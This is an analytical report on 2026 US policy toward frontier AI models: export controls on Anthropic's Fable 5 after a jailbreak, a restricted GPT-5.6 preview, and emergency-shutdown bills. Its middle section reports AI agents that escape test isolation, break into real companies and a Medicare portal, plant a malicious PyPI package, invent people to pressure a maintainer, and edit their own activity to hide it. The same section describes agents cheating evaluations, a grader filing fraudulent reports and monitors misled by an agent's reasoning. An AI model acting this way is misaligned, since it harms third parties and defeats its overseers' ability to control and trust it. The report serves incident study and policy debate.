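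The provisions that Lutnick cited are also an awkward fit for his order. One concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreign person. Mayer Brown thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a worldwide ban on that ground. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process attached to it (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

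Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", while Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the action against Anthropic. In late June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to release the model only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), no administration had previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the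 model had "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the strongest version of GPT-5.6 rivalled Mythos Preview on a test of exploit-writing while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, however, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working exploit by itself.

The preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations. OpenAI complied but objected in the same announcement, writing that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems and others. CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public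 the next day, 13 days after the preview began. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Sam Altman described the talks with Lutnick and Bessent as a "collaborative back and forth".

A White House official objected to the words "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies." That was legally correct, because nobody had ordered OpenAI to do anything. But Kessler, the official who enforces export controls, made the process sound less than voluntary in the House that month. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

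### Licensing without a statute

The framework that officials finished in August could have replaced these private negotiations with known rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the companies at the 4 August meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The June order classifies the hacking benchmarks but not the framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official defended withholding the framework anyway, saying the government need not share a document with everyone just because it is unclassified.

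On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. The unusually broad coalition that signed it included Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for smaller government, and Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that showing the framework only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could lead to regulatory capture, in which the biggest firms shape the rules meant to restrain them.

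The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made the most detailed case that the administration had created a licensing system. It conceded that no single step had done so, but argued that the export controls, the limited preview and the secret framework together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agreed that a licensing regime might be necessary but called this "the worst version of one", because officials had acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

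The charge fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Anthropic faced an actual licence requirement. Lutnick told it to apply for an "individually-validated license" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg and described in News Times (2026). OpenAI faced only a request, though the recent action against Anthropic added pressure to comply. An administration official told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. If officials hold to that, developers of the strongest models will in practice need permission, without the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that a licensing statute would normally provide.

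Five Democratic senators asked for those protections on 3 August in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked how a company could see the case against it, submit technical evidence and seek reconsideration, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. Their main argument was that if customers cannot predict whether an American model will still be available next week, some will choose a Chinese one. As evidence, they cited a Chinese lab on the US trade blacklist whose share price roughly doubled after the Anthropic order. One share price is weak evidence, but any business that had built Fable 5 into its products would have the incentive they describe.

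Existing law allowed a more orderly approach. Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could publish a control for models above stated technical limits, so every developer would know what concerned the government. Anthropic wanted Congress to act. On the night it shut the models down, the company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

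### The government's security case

The administration's defence starts from Anthropic's own warnings. The company had withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, then released a model of the same class to the public, relying mainly on safeguards to prevent misuse. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release," a government will eventually believe you. If the safeguards failed, criminals and foreign spies would have the same tool as the Glasswing partners. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official who believed that could not reasonably have waited for Congress to write a licensing law. Even the Center for American Progress accepted that the action "may have been legitimate" and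 that another administration might have done the same.

The evidence about this jailbreak is much less alarming. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

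Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, which shows only that Amazon's technique had not yet produced anything special. A bypass that unlocks a harmless task could still be a first step towards one that unlocks a dangerous task. Anthropic answered that the technique was narrow and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of hacking tasks. It also said that CAISI, the government's own tester, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong, even though the recall had been justified by their weakness.

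Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. He said CAISI does this work, but in the exchange S&P Global reported, he did not say what it had found. Officials had good reason to investigate and perhaps to ask for a pause. But the public evidence does little to justify a worldwide recall at 90 minutes' notice, particularly if officials were demanding safeguards that nobody can bypass, as press accounts suggested. Security experts told Herrera and Nolan that no developer knows how to build such safeguards.

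### Retaliation and the Pentagon case

With so little public evidence, people judged the order partly by their opinion of the officials behind it. The administration and Anthropic had been fighting since February over the limits the company set on military use of Claude. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right to remove the company from the Pentagon. Kahn reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme hawkishness about national security.

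The Center for American Progress worried about favouritism as well as revenge. It said a president with an unpublished list of trusted partners could give his own party's national committee a powerful model before an election and leave the other party's committee off the list. He could also delay one company's release while allowing a release by a competitor his family had invested in. The think tank did not allege that either had happened.

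Several facts count against the theory that the June order was simply revenge. Bessent, who took Jassy's call, had earlier worked to repair relations with Anthropic. The controls ended within three weeks. OpenAI, which had no such feud with the administration, also had to limit its release. It received a request rather than an order, but it agreed, whereas Anthropic, by the government's account, refused. However, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials complained Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, although that order imposed no duty on developers. This suggests that they were punishing a lack of deference as well as responding to a risk.

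In the earlier dispute, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results.

A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally blocked one designation on 26 March and ruled against the government in August. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Trump and Hegseth had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The judge described the record of evidence the government supplied to justify this as "slim".

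In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. MeriTalk reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a national-security risk (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)).

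The two rulings do not strictly contradict each other, because the statutes differ. The California decision gives some support to the fear of retaliation, since officials had unlawfully labelled an AI company a security risk with little on record to justify it. But that decision concerns the Pentagon, not the Commerce Department. The appeals ruling supports the government's claim that it had a genuine security reason for at least one of its measures, and shows how much deference a court may give officials who offer such a reason.

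Anthropic made a similar point on 13 October when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, with no need to show hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). CCIA, the technology industry's trade association, also criticised the ruling for leaving contractors less certain of where they stand (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

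The speed of court review matters at least as much as its outcome. The California court took about four weeks to provisionally block one designation, and the Washington court took more than six months to rule on the other. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. A company that loses a model for a few weeks may lose its customers or agree to the government's terms before a judge looks at the evidence. The Center for American Progress therefore wanted Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model only with mandatory disclosure, guaranteed access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It named the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced that summer, as an early attempt at this.

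## Break-ins by AI agents disclosed from July to October 2026

Lutnick imposed the June export controls because officials feared that criminals or foreign spies would misuse a strong model. A different danger became public in July, when it emerged that agents at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems during a test without being told to. Anthropic then searched its own records and found similar cases, and Meta, Google and Britain's AI Security Institute also reported some. Developers or testing bodies were running nearly all of these agents internally, without the safeguards that come with public models.

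### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts open-source models and datasets. In early July OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

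OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that its public products use to block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to find out the most the models could do. It was also not running its usual monitors, which check a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works out its next step. That left isolation as the main protection. The agents had no direct internet access and could reach only an internal server that supplied software packages. They got out through a flaw in the server's software that its maker did not know about.

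OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but since May agents in training had been leaving one another messages on the same server. In late May an internal team noticed some of the messaging, along with forbidden internet access. The next alarm came on 4 July, when the agents' traffic knocked the server out, but the leaders who handled it did not grasp its significance. Security staff rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July agents had built a new board and were back on the internet. Two days later one of them found exposed credentials for Hugging Face accounts online, and over the following weekend agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

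About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which cites an investigation by the independent evaluator METR. Some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files as they looked for a way to cheat on the benchmark. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task, and that they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. They had read the benchmark's published code and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

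Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous agent system. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. Safeguards on commercial AI models had blocked its requests for help analysing the attack because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so it used an open-weight model instead. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the first break-in. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day.

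The damage was modest for an intrusion of this size. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace its keys. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets, though GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. Agents also got into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform.

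METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster. OpenAI's technical report does cover the missed warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

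### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents the company found. Anthropic discovered a fourth in August while collecting records for METR.

All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises that a contractor had built. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Nobody had set limits on where the models could look for the flag. Anthropic had turned off the classifiers and monitoring that it uses for public models, but the models still had their safety training.

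- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Over four runs it took credentials and several hundred rows of customer or other production data, and it deleted some records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into that company's database.
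- An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.

The first three incidents Anthropic disclosed dated back as far as April. The company found them on 24 July, told the contractor and began contacting the affected organisations three days later, and told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. The January incident went undetected for about seven months, and Anthropic disclosed it in September. By then the company had searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and had found nothing else as serious.

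In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to misalignment. In its view, people had set the tests up badly, and the models had, arguably reasonably, mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in its September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now faulted the models for *biased reasoning* (reading the evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and *recklessness* (pressing on with a task even when that could do harm).

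The change was based largely on experiments in which researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from different points in the PyPI incident and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the target was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Separate copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the preceding history were much more likely to judge that it came from a real system. This suggests the model could recognise the signs but discounted them once it was well into the task.

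Opus 4.7 did better in one respect, going ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised it. In July, Anthropic had expressed cautious optimism because the internal research model had stopped on its own, but the model kept attacking in most of the re-runs.

Anthropic also built a test that imitated the misconfigured exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to in about 30%. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so their results are weak evidence of what they would do to a real target.

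### The AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, also had an incident while Anthropic was reviewing its records. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having agents solve hacking challenges on them, in 122 runs with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, but had not told them to leave real people alone. It had also disabled the developers' classifiers.

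AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public open-source project, invented several people, and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

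The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. AISI is a public body, so part of the British government knew about the incident as soon as the monitoring detected it. The public learned of it on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

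A faulty prompt explains some of this behavior, because in some runs it wrongly led the agent to think that no solution existed within the rules. But agents in other runs behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a follow-up based on replays of the scenario. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real and unrelated person, although its answers to separate questions often described attacking as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

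### Meta, Google and a German wiki

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case, which involved one company, in August. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The Decoder reported that METR had by then documented dozens of less prominent episodes of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, and was asking developers to log such episodes systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious.

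OpenAI had meanwhile not disclosed another case. From mid-May, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. They used the site to swap tips on cheating in their evaluations, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident had done on OpenAI's own server. Outside researchers published the evidence in September. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks and had stayed quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The company answered that the episode resembled ones it had already shared. It also argued, according to Fortune (2026), that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, which is true and is a problem that a reporting law would fix.

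### The Medicare portal

The Medicare breach shows more clearly than the cases above how long a government can go without knowing it has been hacked. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the rest from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

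OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator were told nine days after the email arrived. The breach became public on about 24 September, some three months after it happened.

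The agent had read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. Coker (2026) confirms in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that some of the files it read were not public. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the late notice. Three other government systems may also have been affected. The government set up a taskforce and now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it plans for 2027.

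Services Australia was also slow, but its delays lasted days. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the breach and another four weeks to report it.

### OpenAI's list of 19 cases

In September OpenAI began publishing cases under a new disclosure framework. The first six involved unreleased models whose actions included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. By 16 October the company's page listed 19 cases. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later.

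OpenAI marked two of the October additions as critical. In one, an agent doing a research task got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The agent questioned several times in its chain of thought whether this was ethical. In the other, an agent looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them. In a less serious case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it to finish a task. It had questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the owner had "effectively abandoned" the money.

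Those agents were doing research or other errands, and the automated graders that scored them did not reliably penalize the break-ins. In the hospital case, the grader marked some of the agent's responses correct. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, argued in September that OpenAI's training had probably rewarded cheating that the scoring program did not notice, which makes a model more likely to cheat again. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, extended its monitoring and blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. In the most recent case on the list, from 6 October, an AI model that OpenAI was using as a grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

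### Badly behaved models or badly run tests

Several security specialists thought the tests were the problem. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, for the security company Sophos, wrote that the Hugging Face breach was more about containment than about the attacker, and drew the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the attacks in AISI's test were "entirely unsurprising" with internet access on and the classifiers off (Willison).

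The developers' own measurements strongly support this view. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. If its current monitors had been running in July, they would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked Anthropic's three main incidents. 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on OpenAI's message board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved, so the company had in effect set many agents to work on problems with no known way to finish.

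But a bad test explains only why a model could do harm, not why Opus 4.7 attacked a company after working out that it was real, or why stronger evidence of a real target made so little difference to Mythos 5. Conditions at OpenAI did not force the agents to attack either. Some of those that found the message board wrote that the attack was unethical and left. One paused over the same concern, then carried on when another agent posted "GO", apparently treating the post as permission.

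The cases that had nothing to do with hacking seem to me the hardest to explain away.

 

Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, when nobody has asked them to carry out a cyberattack. But the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was researching medical spending, so an agent can clearly break into a system without being told to attack. Anthropic may still be right about Claude, because that agent used another company's model and lacked the public safeguards.

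The two explanations also overlap, because developers choose how to train their models. OpenAI found that probing of its infrastructure and unauthorised messages between agents both increased during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training had reinforced the probing. Anthropic looked for a similar cause but found none. Both companies eventually accepted both kinds of blame. Anthropic conceded a "failure of operational security" and acknowledged that its models are not "perfectly aligned", according to TechSpot. In Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

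Poor test design is the easier problem for a government to regulate, because officials could require isolated test environments, live monitoring and checks on contractors without judging any model's character. They already impose similar rules on laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The rules would have to bind the government too, since AISI's agents attacked real people from a government test, and CAISI also tests models with safeguards removed. A law that sent every frontier model to official testers would create more places where such attacks could start.

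If the models are at fault, officials have a reason to examine how a model behaves before its developer gives it powerful tools, and perhaps to hold it back. But the tests are not yet good enough to base such decisions on. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct as serious as Mythos 5's. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real. A model may also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Requiring models to pass such tests for a licence could therefore give false reassurance, although a failed test would still be informative.

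Better containment therefore looks like the surer first step, but the incidents suggest it may not be enough. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that the company had tested and believed to be sealed. Monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Neither explanation settles who is criminally liable when an agent breaks in without being instructed to, a question that Congress took up in the autumn.

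### Models that never reach the public

Most of the spring proposals concerned the release of a model. The June order, for example, offers the government up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer passes it to trusted partners. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model in the Hugging Face attack as a prototype "not intended for release", so a review that begins when a company prepares a release would never have covered it. Such a review would also have missed Anthropic's internal research model, and an early version of a model such as Opus 4.6 can do damage before its review is due.

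CAISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it on 9 July, and within days agents running on it were taking part in the attack. OpenAI was running the model without the public version's protections. A further limit of such testing is that approval of a product with safeguards is little evidence of what the same model will do in a laboratory without them.

Companies are likely to keep strong models in house for some time before selling them, and may never sell some of them. Anthropic's August risk report describes an internal model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* had already argued that control should centre on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation, while keeping testing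 before deployment. It based this on an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of that model, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using and monitoring it.

California's law comes closest to covering internal use, since it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risk. But its incident rules have the same gap as New York's, so developers probably would not have had to report these break-ins.

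A lower threshold for reportable harm would help, but a reporting deadline usually starts only when the company knows what happened. Under a 72-hour rule that covered the Medicare breach, officials would have learned of it in mid-August instead of September, still almost two months late. Anthropic did not look for its incidents until a rival had disclosed one. Requiring companies to monitor agents as they run would therefore help more than only requiring them to report incidents. No agency could read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so it would have to inspect the developers' monitoring and rely on it for the rest. The kind of emergency order that members of Congress began proposing in July could in principle also stop an internal model, if officials knew it existed.

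## The first bills for emergency shutdown orders, July 2026

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, members of the House introduced the first two bills that would let a federal official order a frontier model shut down. Each had one lead sponsor from each party. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu of California and Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would set a fairly low bar for an order but exempt anything that happens during testing. The FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce as part of a wider law on reporting and outside checks. It would cover testing and internal use, but the Secretary would first have to find a risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage.

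### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that offer an AI system through a hosted service or similar connection, if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would work out the detailed rules on coverage.

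These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut down the whole system. CISA would also consider requiring milder controls, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The agency would have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

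The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any proportionate step after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of the following would count:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million;
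- it hides an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down;
- it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The department could issue subpoenas and inspect a company's premises to check that it had obeyed an order. Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions.

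An order would have no expiry date. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

### The case for a kill switch

In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) mainly argued that Commerce had to improvise with a trade law when it imposed the June export controls, and had no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". He compared the power he wanted to American regulators' existing powers to recall food, toys and cars. He also cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability, but those voters do not necessarily support giving the department the power to order a shutdown.

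It is unclear whether the bill would have helped in June. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as a response to both the Hugging Face break-in and the trouble over Anthropic's models. But the trouble with Fable 5 was a jailbreak in which no model acted on its own, and that is hard to fit into any of the bill's four kinds of incident. Lieu wrote of stopping a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", but the bill lets the Secretary act only after an incident has occurred. Officials worried about another jailbreak might therefore use export law again, which the bill would not prevent.

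A shutdown capability also does little good if nobody knows when to use it. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point in the Hugging Face attack if its staff had understood what was happening. The bill requires companies to build a shutdown capability and report incidents, but not to monitor their agents. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) pointed out that the government would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies.

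Some critics rejected emergency shutdown orders altogether. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* describes a model that takes down air traffic control and locks its operators out of their own servers, then argues that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". That may be a fair criticism of the most dramatic scenarios, but the July incidents were real and much more ordinary.

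The words "kill switch" in the bill's title also created a diplomatic problem, because foreign governments had started to worry about relying on models that Washington could turn off. According to POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

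On CNBC in August, Lieu said that Congress needed to pass the bill that year and that the bill would not slow companies' development of their models. He acknowledged that it did not cover open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Obernolte and Trahan's bill is longer and more ambitious. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that they had released less than two months earlier. The introduced text is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement. Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of the four other sponsors, cited the escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

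The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Each higher tier keeps the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model by the time of deployment; reports of critical safety incidents |
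| Large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration with Commerce, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

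The lowest tier has no revenue requirement, so a laboratory that sells nothing would still have to report incidents. But the higher tiers cover only developers that meet both the revenue test and the spending test. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, thinks this is a loophole because a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, he proposed that meeting either test should be enough.

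The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The Act covers four kinds of incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. California counts loss of control only if somebody dies or is hurt. The Act drops that condition, which closes most of the gap in the state laws, but it doesn't define "loss of control". Each violation of the reporting rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

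### Independent verifiers

The yearly audit would only check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Very large developers would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough. The verifier would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it could not block a release. Gary Marcus had recommended a similar test to senators in 2023.

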